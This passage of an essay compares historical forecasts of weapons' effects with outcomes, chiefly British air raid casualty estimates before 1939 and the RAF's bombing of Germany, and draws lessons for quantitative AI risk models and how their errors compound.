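# Forecasts of new weapons compared with their effects, and what the record means for AI threat models

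## How a forecast about a weapon can be wrong

In 1937 British planners assumed that air raids would kill 600,000 people in sixty days. The official historian Richard Titmuss writes in *The Expected Consequences* that the raids, which came in 1940, were far less destructive than the experts had thought likely. The scientists at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that built the atomic bomb, instead underestimated their weapon. Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos* reports that six days before the first test explosion in July 1945, they put its most probable force at 4,000 tons of TNT. The final calculation was 21,000 tons, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information.

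Governments and armies have to act on forecasts of this kind long before anyone can check them. Companies that build artificial intelligence, and the officials who regulate them, now face the same difficulty. They want to know whether an AI system could help someone shut down a power grid or make a pathogen, and how much harm would follow. They set out their answers in threat models, which are explicit accounts of who could cause a harm, by what steps, with what means, and how likely each step is. The *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), published by the AI industry's association, the Frontier Model Forum, describes the method as adapted from cybersecurity and national security. AI forecasters have a few years of results to learn from, compared with a century for military forecasters.

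*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modeling into mapping the causal paths from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and how severe each path is. A forecaster can therefore be wrong by leaving out a path or by misjudging the likelihood or severity of one they include.

### Capability and effect

A capability forecast predicts what a technology will be able to do and when. An effect forecast predicts the harm or change that follows once people use the technology and others respond. The Los Alamos estimate was a capability forecast, and the British one was an effect forecast. Being good at capability forecasts does not make someone good at effect forecasts. An engineer might predict a bomber's range and load exactly and still have no idea how bombing will affect a city's morale.

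Capability forecasts have been more accurate than their reputation suggests. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assesses 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. They came from five sources, including a think-tank report and an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, cyber and electronic warfare, and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65.

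A forecast counted as correct if such a system had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally, anywhere in the world. Kott and Perconti deliberately left out effects. They reasoned that a military technology's impact often can't be seen until a sizeable war breaks out, and that whether anyone goes to war is a political question that deserves its own forecast. The 0.76 is therefore decent evidence that people can foresee machines twenty years ahead, but it doesn't measure whether they can foresee how those machines will affect people.

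The same gap between capability and harm appears in work on AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, argues that an AI model's capabilities are sources of risk and not risks in themselves. A higher score on a hacking test does not translate directly into more damage, because the damage also depends on the attackers, their targets and the targets' defences.

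### From capability to harm

Several steps separate a weapon from the harm it causes. The weapon has to work. Someone who has it must decide to use it, and may use it once or ten thousand times. Each use does some damage. Defenders stop part of the damage with countermeasures, which include anything they do to reduce a weapon's effect, from wearing gas masks to patching software. Finally, society reacts. People can add to the harm by panicking or halting trade, or reduce it by moving away, making repairs and getting used to the danger.

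Written as a product, the expected harm $H$ is

$$H = p_w \times p_u \times N \times D \times g \times R$$

Here $p_w$ is the probability that the weapon works, and $p_u$ is the probability that someone uses it, given that it works. $N$ is the number of uses, $D$ is the damage each use would do if there were no defence, and $g$ is the share of that damage that defenders fail to stop. $R$ is the effect of society's reaction, which is 1 if the reaction changes nothing, more than 1 if it makes matters worse, and less than 1 if people adapt. Because the terms are multiplied, any one of them near zero keeps the total near zero, so even a very lethal weapon causes no casualties if nobody uses it.

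People who model AI risks use formulas similar to this one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that every step of the attack succeeds, and the damage from a success. Murray and colleagues estimate these terms first for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then for attackers with an AI system of a given ability. The difference measures uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve at a task with an AI system than with other available tools. Defence has no separate term, because the experts who estimate each step are supposed to allow for it. The method takes little account of society's reaction, and Murray and colleagues do not claim that it suits harms that spread by cascading effects over time.

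When modellers have no historical data, they ask people for estimates. Few specialists know both AI and, say, malware, so some modellers turn to superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Experts at a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues thought that some superforecasters could compete with specialists on certain questions. They left open whether this holds for questions as technical as how much an AI system helps an attacker at one step of a cyberattack.

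A product of fixed numbers also leaves out how attackers and defenders respond to each other, which matters a good deal for weapons. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current AI risk models show one likely line of attack against one assumed state of the defences. Real defenders adapt, and attackers change tactics in reply, sometimes within a single attack. In the formula, $g$ should fall as defenders learn and rise again when attackers find a way round them. Modellers can build that in, but they then need many more numbers that nobody knows well.

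### How errors compound

Small errors in the terms can produce a large error in their product. For example, if a weapon certainly works, five uncertain terms remain. One forecaster might set every term 1.5 times too high, and another might set every term 1.5 times too low. The figures below are invented.

| Term | True value | Forecaster who errs high | Forecaster who errs low |
|---|---|---|---|
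| Probability of use | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Number of uses | 100 | 150 | 67 |
| Deaths per use without defence | 20 | 30 | 13.3 |
| Share that defenders fail to stop | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Society's reaction | 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Expected deaths | 720 | about 5,470 | about 95 |

Suppose two forecasters each multiply five terms, and one sets every term too high by a factor of 1.5 while the other sets every term too low by the same factor. The high forecast is 7.6 times the true value, and the low one is too low by the same factor. The two forecasts differ almost 58-fold, although neither forecaster made a conspicuous error on any single term.

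The error in the product depends heavily on whether the individual errors are in the same direction. If each were independently as likely to be high as low, they would partly cancel, and the product would typically be off by a factor of about 2.5. Errors are in the same direction when they have a common cause, such as a general dread of the weapon or confidence that it will have little effect.

Caution is another common cause of error. An analyst may choose a pessimistic value for every input. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) points out that the result is then more pessimistic than any of its parts. Suppose a forecast multiplies five independent inputs that are equally uncertain and follow the lognormal distribution, a skewed bell curve that Bogen used for illustration. If the analyst sets each input at a level it has only a 5 percent chance of exceeding, the true product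 has about one chance in 8,500 of exceeding the analyst's estimate, not the one in twenty that a reader might assume.

A different error arises when the terms themselves depend on each other, and it tends to make forecasts too low. Suppose a new attack tool is equally likely to be weak or strong. If it is weak, ten groups try it and a tenth of them succeed. If it is strong, fifty try it and half succeed. Multiplying the average number of groups, 30, by the average success rate, 30 percent, gives a forecast of nine successful attacks. The true average is 13, because the weak case yields one and the strong case 25.

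Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers. Jackson and colleagues find that most current AI risk models treat their inputs as independent, rarely with any justification. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Accounting for such dependencies is laborious because any two inputs might be related, and the number of pairs grows from ten with five inputs to forty-five with ten.

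Modellers can work through only a few of the ways an AI system might do harm, and leaving out the rest also lowers their estimate of the total risk. The workshop's participants therefore suggested that many current methods give something like a lower bound on that total. A threat model can overestimate the risk from every attack it describes and still underestimate the overall risk.

### Why forecasts are hard to score

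Some famous wrong forecasts were worst-case planning figures rather than true forecasts. Planners choose such a figure so that preparations will suffice if things go badly, and they need not think it the most likely outcome. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) defines a "reasonable worst-case scenario" as the worst plausible version of a risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes. In its pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill. If only a tenth did, it would be unfair to call the register mistaken, because such scenarios "are not a prediction of what is most likely to happen", as the Cabinet Office stated in an earlier edition.

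Los Alamos kept its prediction separate from its planning figure. Its best estimate of the yield was 4,000 tons, but its safety arrangements allowed for 20,000. The actual yield was about five times the estimate and close to the safety allowance. The British figure is harder to classify. Titmuss defended the planners on the ground that a government had to consider the worst that might happen. Yet he also wrote that the attack fell far short of what the experts "had believed likely", which would make the figure a prediction. It rested on a fixed ratio of casualties per ton (people killed and injured, divided by the tons of bombs dropped). By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where that ratio came from, and under those conditions people easily come to believe a planning figure.

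Other forecasts are conditional. They predict what will happen if a stated event occurs, so they can't be checked if it never does. Abbot Smith, in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, gave the standard example from his work on the US intelligence community's joint assessments around 1969. Analysts would estimate how other countries would respond to some American action, the United States would not take that action, and nobody learned whether the estimate was right.

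Forecasts of catastrophes usually can't be tested as a whole. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, as Jackson and colleagues observe, but the AI catastrophes that modellers worry about have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Modellers can still test the terms of a forecast one at a time. The British figure assumed sixty days of bombing on a scale that the German air force never reached, so the total went untested, but the bombing that did occur tested the estimate of casualties per ton of bombs.

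A warning may also prevent the harm it predicts by prompting people to act. Anyone who simply compares such a self-defeating forecast with the outcome will count it as an error. Smith imagined an event that really did have a 60 percent chance of happening until the government read the estimate and stopped it. The estimate was then entirely right, he wrote, "or was it?" Anyone whose forecast failed can claim that the warning worked, so the claim is credible only if someone can name the countermeasure, show that the warning prompted it, and give some reason to think the harm would otherwise have occurred.

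The wording of a forecast also affects whether people judge it wrong. In the convention Smith described, "probable" meant a chance of about 60 or 65 percent, and "possible" expressed no probability at all. A single outcome cannot refute a 60 percent forecast, but a hundred such forecasts are wrong as a group if far more or far fewer than sixty come true. Readers rarely wait to judge forecasts as a group. In September 1962, an American estimate discussed at length whether the Soviet Union would put missiles in Cuba. It left the impression that the Soviets probably would not, but they did. Smith thought the analysts had wanted to convey the more useful point that the move was unlikely but grave enough for the government to prepare for it. He supposed that people would still have scored them as wrong if they had written exactly that.

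Forecasts are easier to check when they include numbers. Murray and colleagues note that a prediction of "significantly" more damage is hard to refute, whereas a prediction of ten times more damage is clearly in doubt if yearly losses do not change. Even with numbers, the score depends on the scoring rule. Kott and Perconti could raise their score from 0.76 to 0.81 by counting as correct every forecast that was at least half right, or to 0.89 by counting every forecast that pointed to a promising line of research. They also cite an earlier study by Fye and colleagues, which required the event to occur close to the predicted year and found that only 14 percent of long-range technology forecasts succeeded.

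The forecasts that people remember are also not a fair sample. Important intelligence estimates that turned out wrong drew more notice than those that turned out right. Smith tried to work out what share of the estimates had been right, but gave up. Nearly twenty years of them contained at least 25,000 judgments, most too easy to deserve credit, and counting only the important ones meant deciding which those were. He conceded that a hostile critic could compile a long list of errors, and that a friend could answer with a massive collection of successes. Kott and Perconti's list also leaves out technologies that arrived without any of its forecasters having predicted them, and such a surprise can harm a country more than a false alarm.

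The same caution applies to the weapons and AI systems compared in the sections below. The selection deliberately includes both overestimates and underestimates, so counting them would not show how often forecasts of new weapons are too high or too low in general.

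## Air raids on Britain: the forecast of 1924 to 1939 and the raids of 1940 and 1941

The British figure of 600,000 deaths in sixty days came from multiplying the tons of bombs that Germany might drop by the casualties that each ton would cause. The Air Staff, the officers who directed the Royal Air Force, supplied both numbers. Titmuss traced their origins through thousands of official papers for *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), his history of Britain's wartime social services.

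Many people at the time expected a "knock-out blow", a sudden attack from the air that would force the government to surrender within days or weeks of the outbreak of war (Airminded, *Facing Armageddon*, 2008). In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister then in the cabinet, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through".

### Fifty casualties per ton

German airships first raided Britain on 19 January 1915, when two Zeppelins attacked Great Yarmouth and King's Lynn (Jones, *Air-raid casualties in the First World War*, 2015). Over the whole war, the Germans dropped about 300 tons of bombs on the country and killed or injured 4,820 people, according to Titmuss's chapter *The Expected Attack*. That is 16 casualties per ton. In 1924 the Air Staff wanted a rate for a crowded city, so they looked at London alone, where two daylight raids had caused 121 casualties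 per ton and sixteen night raids in 1917 and 1918 had caused 52. They settled on 50 for densely populated areas and assumed that a third of the casualties would die.

Using the London raids was reasonable because planners expected the city to be the main target, but sixteen night raids were a very small sample. The Air Staff estimated that the raiders dropped 21 tons of bombs, which killed or injured 1,088 people. In a footnote to *The Expected Consequences*, Titmuss listed problems with these figures. The official history of the air war put the tonnage at about 24.5, which would lower the rate to about 45 casualties per ton. Two of the raids, by only seventeen aeroplanes, caused more than 40 percent of the casualties, and 123 people were killed or hurt at a single printing works. British anti-aircraft shells caused 130 of the casualties, and a rush to an air raid shelter caused 28.

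Shell splinters and stampedes hurt people in air raids, but there is no reason to expect the number hurt this way to rise in proportion to the bombs dropped. The rate falls to about 38 if those 158 people are excluded and the higher tonnage is used.

A worse mistake was to assume that casualties per ton would stay constant however many bombs fell. Titmuss pointed out that under thousands of tons of bombs London's population would shrink, as people fled, died or went to hospitals elsewhere, so each further ton would hit fewer people. The planners themselves expected people to flee. In 1934 Winston Churchill, then a backbench member of Parliament, warned that continuous attack would drive three or four million of London's about nine million people out of the city.

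### From 75 tons a day to 700

The heaviest German raid on London in the First World War dropped three tons of bombs. Official estimates of what an enemy might drop in a future war rose steeply from that figure.

| Year of estimate | Expected weight of attack |
|---|---|
| 1922 | 75 tons a day, indefinitely |
| 1924 | 100 tons in the first 24 hours, 75 in the next 24, then 50 a day |
| 1934 | Up to 150 tons a day in the first weeks |
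| 1937 | 644 tons a day, with perhaps 3,500 in the first 24 hours |
| 1939 | 700 tons a day for the first fortnight |

German rearmament explains most of the jump after 1934. *The Expected Attack* also sets out how the Air Staff reached the figure of 644 tons a day. They expected Germany to have 2,520 front-line aircraft by April 1939, including 1,710 bombers able to carry a total of 2,250 tons a day. They assumed that a third of the bombers would go to France, which left 1,500 tons. They then deducted 57 percent of that for British counterattacks, fighters, ground defences, bad weather, forced landings and other losses. The Air Staff therefore did not take Baldwin's remark literally. They called the estimate conservative because they had made no allowance for better aircraft.

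Officials estimating the cost of compensating civilians made the forecast of 600,000 deaths in 1937. They also expected 1,200,000 injured, for a total of 1.8 million casualties. At 50 casualties per ton, that would take 36,000 tons of bombs, or 600 tons a day for sixty days, which is close to the Air Staff's figure of 644 tons a day. The Air Staff had calculated the casualty rate from 21 tons of bombs, and 36,000 tons is about 1,700 times that amount.

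### Barcelona

The Spanish Civil War allowed planners to check the multiplier against modern bombing, and at first they raised it. In March 1938 aircraft dropped a reported 42 tons of bombs on Barcelona and caused 3,000 casualties, or roughly 72 per ton. The Air Raid Precautions Department of the Home Office adopted this rate at the end of the year. A reported 1,000 of the casualties had died, and the department arbitrarily split the rest equally between serious and slight injuries. It then used these figures to calculate how many first aid and rescue parties the country needed.

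About six months later the Home Office received figures for almost the whole war. In Barcelona, 730 tons of bombs had caused 17.2 casualties per ton. Titmuss could not tell from the files whether all the divisions concerned with civil defence saw these figures, or how they interpreted them.

Officials estimated damage to property in a similar way. Raids in the First World War had done £14,250 of damage per ton of bombs on average, but £35,000 per ton in the twelve months to May 1918. Officials used the £35,000 figure and concluded that three weeks of war might destroy property worth £550 million, about 5 percent of the value of all buildings and their contents in Great Britain. In each case they used the rate from a bad period instead of the average, and multiplied it by a tonnage that was itself pessimistic.

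Airminded's *Repost* combines the official assumptions of about 1938: 3,500 tons of bombs on the first day, 700 tons on each later day, a sixty-day war, and 48 people killed or seriously wounded per ton. The resulting totals are 44,800 tons and about 2.15 million people killed or seriously wounded, half of them dead.

Some officials doubted such numbers. *Preparations*, by Titmuss, reports that in 1938 the Ministry of Health's new hospital division asked whether a country could go on fighting with casualties on this scale. The division did not share its doubts with other departments because it did not feel competent to argue with the Air Ministry. When it asked the Minister for the Coordination of Defence for advice, he repeated the Air Ministry's latest calculations. At 72 casualties per ton, the Ministry of Health would have needed 430,000 beds by the fourth week for air raid casualties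 alone. In April 1939 a cabinet committee settled on 300,000 because it thought the country could not provide more.

### The forecast of mass panic

Officials feared panic as well as injury, and they had even less evidence for it. Titmuss found little in the files to support the fear except instinct and some reports of how Londoners had behaved in 1917 and 1918, when as many as 300,000 people took shelter in the Underground on one night. In 1924 a committee concluded from such reports that the effect of future raids on morale would be "out of all proportion greater" than the physical damage. In 1931 the first committee on evacuation saw its task as preventing a disorderly flight from London and suggested a police cordon around the city. By 1938 the Commissioner of Police was asking for 17,000 regular troops to control the expected exodus.

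In October 1938 eighteen psychiatrists told the Ministry of Health that psychiatric casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. According to Titmuss, applying this ratio to the government's casualty estimates gave three to four million cases of panic, hysteria and other neurotic conditions in the first six months. Any exaggeration in the casualty estimates therefore inflated the psychiatric forecast too.

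*Argument of Strain*, Titmuss's chapter on morale, gives the reasoning behind the ratio. The psychiatrists had studied soldiers who broke down in the First World War, and they supposed that civilians, without uniform, training or discipline, would cope less well. But in May 1939 Professor Mira, a psychiatrist in Barcelona, told the ministry that there had been no marked increase in acute psychoses or neuroses there during the civil war.

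### What the bombers did

Germany began its mass attacks on London in September 1940, a year after the war started, and the heavy raids on Britain continued until May 1941. By the time the attacks began, Germany had captured airfields in France and the Low Countries, so its bombers had a much shorter journey than the flight from Germany that prewar planners had assumed.

They still dropped their bombs far more slowly than the planners had expected. In *Arithmetic of Stress*, Titmuss compares the outcome with the forecast of nearly 10,000 tons on London in the first fortnight. His appendix *Weight of Bombs dropped on the United Kingdom during 1939–45* gives a total of 8,200 tons for London over the many months of raids in 1940 and 1941.

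Herbert Morrison, the Home Secretary, told Parliament that 23,767 civilians were killed in the United Kingdom in 1940 and 20,881 in 1941 (Hansard, *HC Deb 03 August 1944 vol 402 c1633W*, 1944). HyperWar's *Civilian Casualties caused in the United Kingdom by Bombing* lists 51,509 people killed by bombing over the whole war, and 60,595 when flying bombs, rockets and long-range guns are included. The number of deaths forecast for sixty days was about ten times the number of civilians killed in nearly six years of war.

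The planners correctly predicted that bombing would be far worse than in the First World War. According to Airminded, bombing killed or seriously wounded more than 16,000 people in Britain in the worst month of the Second World War, compared with about 600 in the worst month of the First.

Just before the war, officials thought that over 400,000 air raid casualties might be in hospital after four weeks of bombing. In September 1940, the worst month, the number in hospital never rose above 7,380, as Titmuss reports in *Hospitals in Demand*. From October to March, the country always had at least 70,000 empty casualty beds.

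### How much of the error came from each term

Titmuss's figures allow a rough breakdown of the error. The comparison below counts all the bombs and casualties of 1940 as if they had occurred between September and December. This overstates the daily averages for those months, which makes the forecasts look more accurate. The casualty figures come from his appendix *Civilian Casualties in Gt. Britain caused by enemy action during 1939–45* and include the slightly injured.

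| | 1937 forecast | 1940 outcome | Forecast divided by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tons of bombs a day | 600 | 286 | 2.1 |
| Casualties per ton | 50 | 3.1 | 16 |
| Casualties a day | 30,000 | 888 | 34 |

The forecast of daily casualties was about 34 times too high. The forecast tonnage was too high by a factor of two, and the forecast casualties per ton by a factor of 16. Titmuss also thought that the error came mainly from the estimate of casualties per ton.

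The factor of 16 has two parts. On large cities at night, a ton of high explosive killed or injured between 15 and 20 people, so the Air Staff's 50 was about three times too high even for the places it was meant for. The remaining factor of five or six arises mostly because the 1937 forecast applied a rate for crowded districts to every ton, although some of the tonnage was incendiary bombs and many bombs fell on suburbs, small towns and fields. In the London region in early 1941, a ton caused about 20 casualties where more than 40 people lived on each acre and only 2.9 where fewer than five did.

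The tonnage figures are uncertain. Until September 1941 British officials mostly estimated the weight of bombs from the number of German flights and an assumed load for each aircraft. For seven heavy raids, German claims were 2.7 times the British estimates. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, gives a much higher figure for London, averaging about 250 tons a day in September 1940. If the German claims were right and the same ratio held for the whole campaign, the bombers dropped about 770 tons a day that autumn, and the prewar tonnage forecast was, if anything, too low. The overestimate of casualties per ton would then account for more than the entire error in the casualty forecast. On either set of figures, the forecast of casualties per ton was less accurate than the forecast of tonnage.

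Better estimates of the multiplier had been available. The rate was 16 for all of Britain in the First World War and 17.2 for Barcelona over almost the whole civil war, both within the range of 15 to 20 that British cities experienced. The earlier British rate matches partly by luck, because it averages crowded streets with open country. Barcelona was a large city under modern bombs, and its record over the longer period would have given planners almost exactly the right number.

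Even a forecast that seems accurate may contain errors of this kind that cancel out. In June 1940 two government scientists, J. D. Bernal and F. Garwood, predicted what 500 bombers would do to Coventry. After the great raid that November, a government publication reported that the results had "exactly confirmed" their forecast of damage and casualties. Titmuss noticed that only 330 bombers had taken part and that they had dropped half as many bombs as the forecast assumed. If the totals did match, each bomb did about twice as much harm as Bernal and Garwood expected.

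### Radar, fighters and the move to night raids

When Baldwin spoke in 1932, Britain had no radar, which detects aircraft by radio echoes. By 1940 a chain of radar stations along the coast gave warning of approaching formations, so controllers could send fighters to meet them. Hugh Dowding, who led the fighter force, wrote that radar's estimates of the number of aircraft were sometimes wrong by 300 or 400 percent. Interception depended more on knowing that a raid was coming, and from where, than on knowing its size.

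According to Weapons and Warfare, losses to British fighters pushed the Germans towards bombing at night during September 1940. This saved lives. The Ministry of Home Security found that day raids caused roughly 50 percent more casualties per ton of bombs. During the day, people were crowded into factories and offices, and raids caught many of them in the street.

The change does not explain much of the forecast's error, though. The Air Staff had based their figure of 50 casualties per ton on night raids, and their figure of 644 tons already included a deduction for fighters. In 1940, British fighters could seldom find bombers in the dark, and most of the bombers got through. Baldwin was broadly right about what night bombers could do, and the larger mistakes were about how the bombing would affect people on the ground.

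### How people behaved

The predicted wave of mental illness did not come. *Argument of Strain* reports that fewer patients with neurotic illnesses attended hospitals and clinics during the raids than before. In 1941, suicides among women in England and Wales were 20 percent below their prewar level. Recruitment into the armed forces distorts the figures for men. In a sample of more than 28,000 cases at clinics between 1940 and 1942, psychiatrists connected only about 3 percent with air raids.

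Most people also kept going to work. The Ministry of Home Security studied absences after heavy raids and found that damage to houses was the only important factor. Workers who lost their homes for good missed about six days on average. In several cities thousands of people walked out into the country each evening to sleep, which alarmed officials. Unless their houses were badly damaged, these people missed no more work than those who stayed at home. Even at the peak, no more than about one Londoner in seven spent the night in a public shelter or an Underground station.

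Greater London's population fell by about 1.44 million between mid-1939 and the end of that September, before any bombs had fallen, and by about 914,000 in the year that included the raids. Titmuss suggested that imagining the bombing may have been worse than living through it. He noted that the most frightened people may have left in 1939 and stayed away, which would weaken the comparison, but he thought this group was fairly small because so many evacuees soon came back.

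The evidence against mass panic is strong, but clinic records are an imperfect measure of distress, so the evidence on private suffering is much weaker. In *Civilian Morale During the Second World War*, Jones, Woolven and colleagues re-examined the medical evidence and also found little sign that admissions for formal mental illness rose appreciably. But they note that civilians had little to gain from going to hospital, and they leave open whether more people developed physical complaints without a clear physical cause, such as some kinds of indigestion. Titmuss cites research that linked bombing to perforated stomach ulcers.

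Jones and colleagues conclude that planners underestimated how adaptable and resourceful people were, and that people coped partly because so many had an active part in the war. Titmuss gives a similar explanation, and adds that people coped better when they could stay with their families and knew they could leave if the strain became too great.

### The harm that planners underestimated

Planners focused on deaths and gave little thought to people who would survive but lose their homes. Roughly, a ton of high explosive dropped on a large city destroyed ten houses, made another 25 temporarily uninhabitable and slightly damaged 80 more. It left about 115 people homeless, 35 of them permanently. For every civilian killed, 35 were made homeless, and by June 1941 about 2.25 million people had lost their homes at least temporarily.

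Officials had expected at least 500,000 houses to be destroyed or damaged beyond repair in the first year, but only about 175,000 were lost up to May 1944. However, each ton of bombs did more damage to houses than they had predicted, while causing fewer casualties. The number of homeless people surprised them, although Titmuss believed that they had enough material before the war to foresee the problem. The exaggerated forecast of deaths may have made homelessness seem a secondary matter, because people killed in the raids would not need shelter.

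### What the overestimate cost and what it bought

The most serious charge against the forecast is that it affected British policy towards Hitler. In October 1941 Churchill, by then prime minister, wrote to Charles Portal, the chief of the Air Staff, warning against expecting too much from the bombing of Germany. He complained that the Air Staff's exaggerated prewar picture of destruction had depressed the statesmen of the day and played a part in the abandonment of Czechoslovakia in 1938, when Britain and France agreed at Munich that Germany could take its border regions. In a passage from his memoirs that *The Expected Consequences* quotes, he recalled that any minister who thought of standing up to Hitler had to imagine the capital in ruins and its people killed.

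The list of official papers in *References to Unpublished Sources* suggests that the estimate of 644 tons dates from January 1937, some twenty months before Munich, so it could have influenced the decision there. But Churchill had opposed the Munich agreement and had reason to blame bad advice for it, and he had himself predicted in 1934 that millions would flee London. Ministers also had other reasons to avoid war in 1938, including the state of Britain's army and public dread of another war. The forecast very probably added to their fear, but it is much harder to establish whether they would have acted differently without it.

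The harm to sick people is better documented. When war broke out, hospitals sent patients home untreated to free beds for the expected casualties, according to a review of Titmuss's book in The Spectator (1950). Beds for ordinary patients remained short throughout the raids. The government paid hospitals to keep casualty beds ready, but hospitals bore most of the cost of treating ordinary patients, so many charitable hospitals kept beds empty as waiting lists grew. London's public hospitals became dangerously overcrowded. Old people with chronic illnesses suffered most. By December 1940 the Ministry of Health had to tell hospitals to admit sick civilians freely wherever waiting lists were growing.

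The forecast also encouraged preparations that reduced casualties. Evacuation clearly protected children. Those under 15 went to hospital with air raid injuries at less than half the rate of women aged 15 to 64, which Titmuss attributed to their removal from the cities. Even a short move helped, since the casualty rate in London's outer boroughs was about a third of the rate in the centre. Shelters worked too, although many people did not use them. After a survey in south London in December 1940, the Ministry of Home Security estimated that full use of nearby shelters would have halved the deaths and serious injuries among people exposed to medium-sized bombs.

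The forecast was therefore partly self-defeating. If shelters and evacuation halved casualties in large cities, a ton of bombs would have caused 30 to 40 casualties there without them, close to the corrected First World War figure of 38. These measures would then explain much of the gap between the forecast of 50 casualties per ton and the actual rate in cities, but would leave most of the 34-fold error unexplained.

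Britain did not need an exaggerated forecast to justify these measures, either. If planners had kept their 36,000 tons but used the later Barcelona rate, they would have predicted about 620,000 people killed or injured in two months. That would surely have been enough for a government to build shelters and send children out of London. The estimate of hospital beds needed would have been much lower.

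Titmuss was more forgiving, writing that the planners could not have known the bombers would wait a year. If the attack had come at once and been as devastating as they feared, he argued, events might not have refuted their anxiety about morale so emphatically. This is a fair defence of the forecast about morale, because nobody learned how Londoners would have behaved with 30,000 casualties a day. It is a weaker defence of the forecast of tonnage, because by British estimates the German air force could not deliver even half of the predicted daily weight of bombs in 1940, when its airfields were much closer to London than in 1939.

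The psychiatrists predicted three psychiatric casualties for every civilian killed or injured, a ratio that could be tested at any scale of attack. About 180,000 civilians were killed or injured in Great Britain in 1940 and 1941, so the ratio implied more than half a million psychiatric patients. Attendance for neurotic illness fell during that period.

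## The bombing of Germany and Japan: what attackers expected and what they achieved

British air officers feared what bombing would do to London, and they expected their own bombers to do much the same to an enemy. In 1917 a committee under Jan Smuts, a South African general in Britain's War Cabinet, said that air attacks on cities and industry might become the main operations of war, with armies and navies "secondary and subordinate". *The Development of Royal Air Force Strategic Bombing Doctrine between the Wars* (Robertson, 1998) describes how the Royal Air Force (RAF) built on that idea after only a cursory look at the raids of the First World War.

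Hugh Trenchard, who led the RAF through the 1920s, admitted in 1919 that the war had ended before anyone could make "sure deductions" about independent bombing. He still held that bombing's effect on morale outweighed its physical effect by twenty to one. Airminded's *The wind vs. the whirlwind* points out that this implied bombers only had to get somewhere near the enemy to terrify civilians. The RAF's air defence exercises generally favoured the bombers, and its senior officers had little idea how hard it would be to navigate long distances over enemy territory.

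American air officers promised accurate bombing. They believed that heavily armed bombers could fly deep into Germany by day without fighter escort and wreck the few industries that the others depended on. Their best crews had bombed so precisely on practice ranges that people spoke of "pickle barrel" bombing. The RAF also began the war with plans to hit individual power stations and oil plants.

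### The Butt Report

On 15 May 1940 the RAF sent 96 bombers against oil plants, railways and factories in the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. According to *Understanding Optimism* (Wang, 2026), only 24 crews claimed to have found their targets, and the raid damaged one of nine oil refineries. In October Richard Peirse, who led the RAF's Bomber Command, estimated that between one in five and one in three of his aircraft found their primary target. Yet in January 1941 the Air Staff proposed to cripple Germany's synthetic oil industry, assuming that half the aircraft would find their primary target and that the average aiming error would be 300 yards. The Air Staff already had photographs showing no major damage to two oil plants at Gelsenkirchen, on which crews had supposedly dropped 262 tons of high explosive.

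Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, then had a civil servant named David Bensusan-Butt check crews' reports of where they had bombed. Some bombers carried cameras that photographed the ground at about the moment of bombing. Butt examined 633 photographs from June and July 1941, identified the locations where he could, and compared them with the crews' reports.

Butt reported in August that about two-thirds of the crews sent out claimed to have attacked their target, and that only a third of those had come within five miles of it. That is a little over one in five of all aircraft sent out. Among crews who claimed an attack, two-thirds of those sent to French ports came within five miles of the target, but only a tenth of those sent to the Ruhr did. The share was two-fifths under a full moon and one-fifteenth with no moon. A circle five miles in radius covers more than 75 square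 miles, so many of the crews who came within five miles must have bombed open country.

Bomber Command's officers objected that the weather had been bad and the sample small. One suggested that squadron commanders gave the cameras to the crews they trusted least, though Arthur Harris, who took over Bomber Command in February 1942, later thought the best crews had them. Butt himself warned that crews had taken nearly half the photographs before or after they bombed. These were reasonable doubts about the exact figures, but they could hardly raise one in ten over the Ruhr to the one in two that the oil plan assumed. Portal thought the numbers might be "wide of the mark" but still called night navigation perhaps the greatest operational problem his force faced.

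The RAF had therefore forecast its own aircraft's capabilities badly, though it could have tested them in peacetime. Prewar planners had been much more careful about German bombers, and had more than halved their estimate of the tonnage those bombers would drop.

### A plan to break Germany in six months

Since crews could not find factories at night, the Air Staff proposed to bomb whole towns. They took their yardstick from the German raid on Coventry in November 1940, which they put at one ton of bombs for every 800 inhabitants. By their reckoning, it had cut the city's activity by 63 percent the next morning, and recovery had taken 35 days. They supposed that six such raids over six months would put a town beyond recovery. For 43 German towns with 15 million inhabitants, each month would require

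$$\frac{15{,}000{,}000}{800} = 18{,}750 \text{ tons on target}$$

The planners expected only a quarter of the aircraft to attack the target, so the force would have to carry 75,000 tons of bombs a month. A squadron of 16 bombers could carry 300 tons a month by flying 100 sorties with three tons each, so the plan needed 250 squadrons, or 4,000 bombers. In September 1941 Portal told Churchill that such a force could break Germany in six months.

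Like the prewar forecast for London, the calculation extrapolated from a very small sample of bombing to a far larger scale. Churchill replied that experience had shown the effects of bombing to be "greatly exaggerated", and that German raids had strengthened the British people. He predicted at most "a heavy and I trust a seriously increasing annoyance".

Later studies of the bombed English cities supported him. *The Offensive at Risk*, a chapter of the Canadian official history of the air war, reports that the studies found no panic, and that air raids had reduced production in Hull and Birmingham by no more than 5 percent. One officer had concluded from the raids on Bristol that workers' morale was more vulnerable than factory buildings, but he admitted he had been wrong. Portal and Harris preferred the evidence from prisoners, neutral newspapers and secret agents, which suggested that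 German morale might crack.

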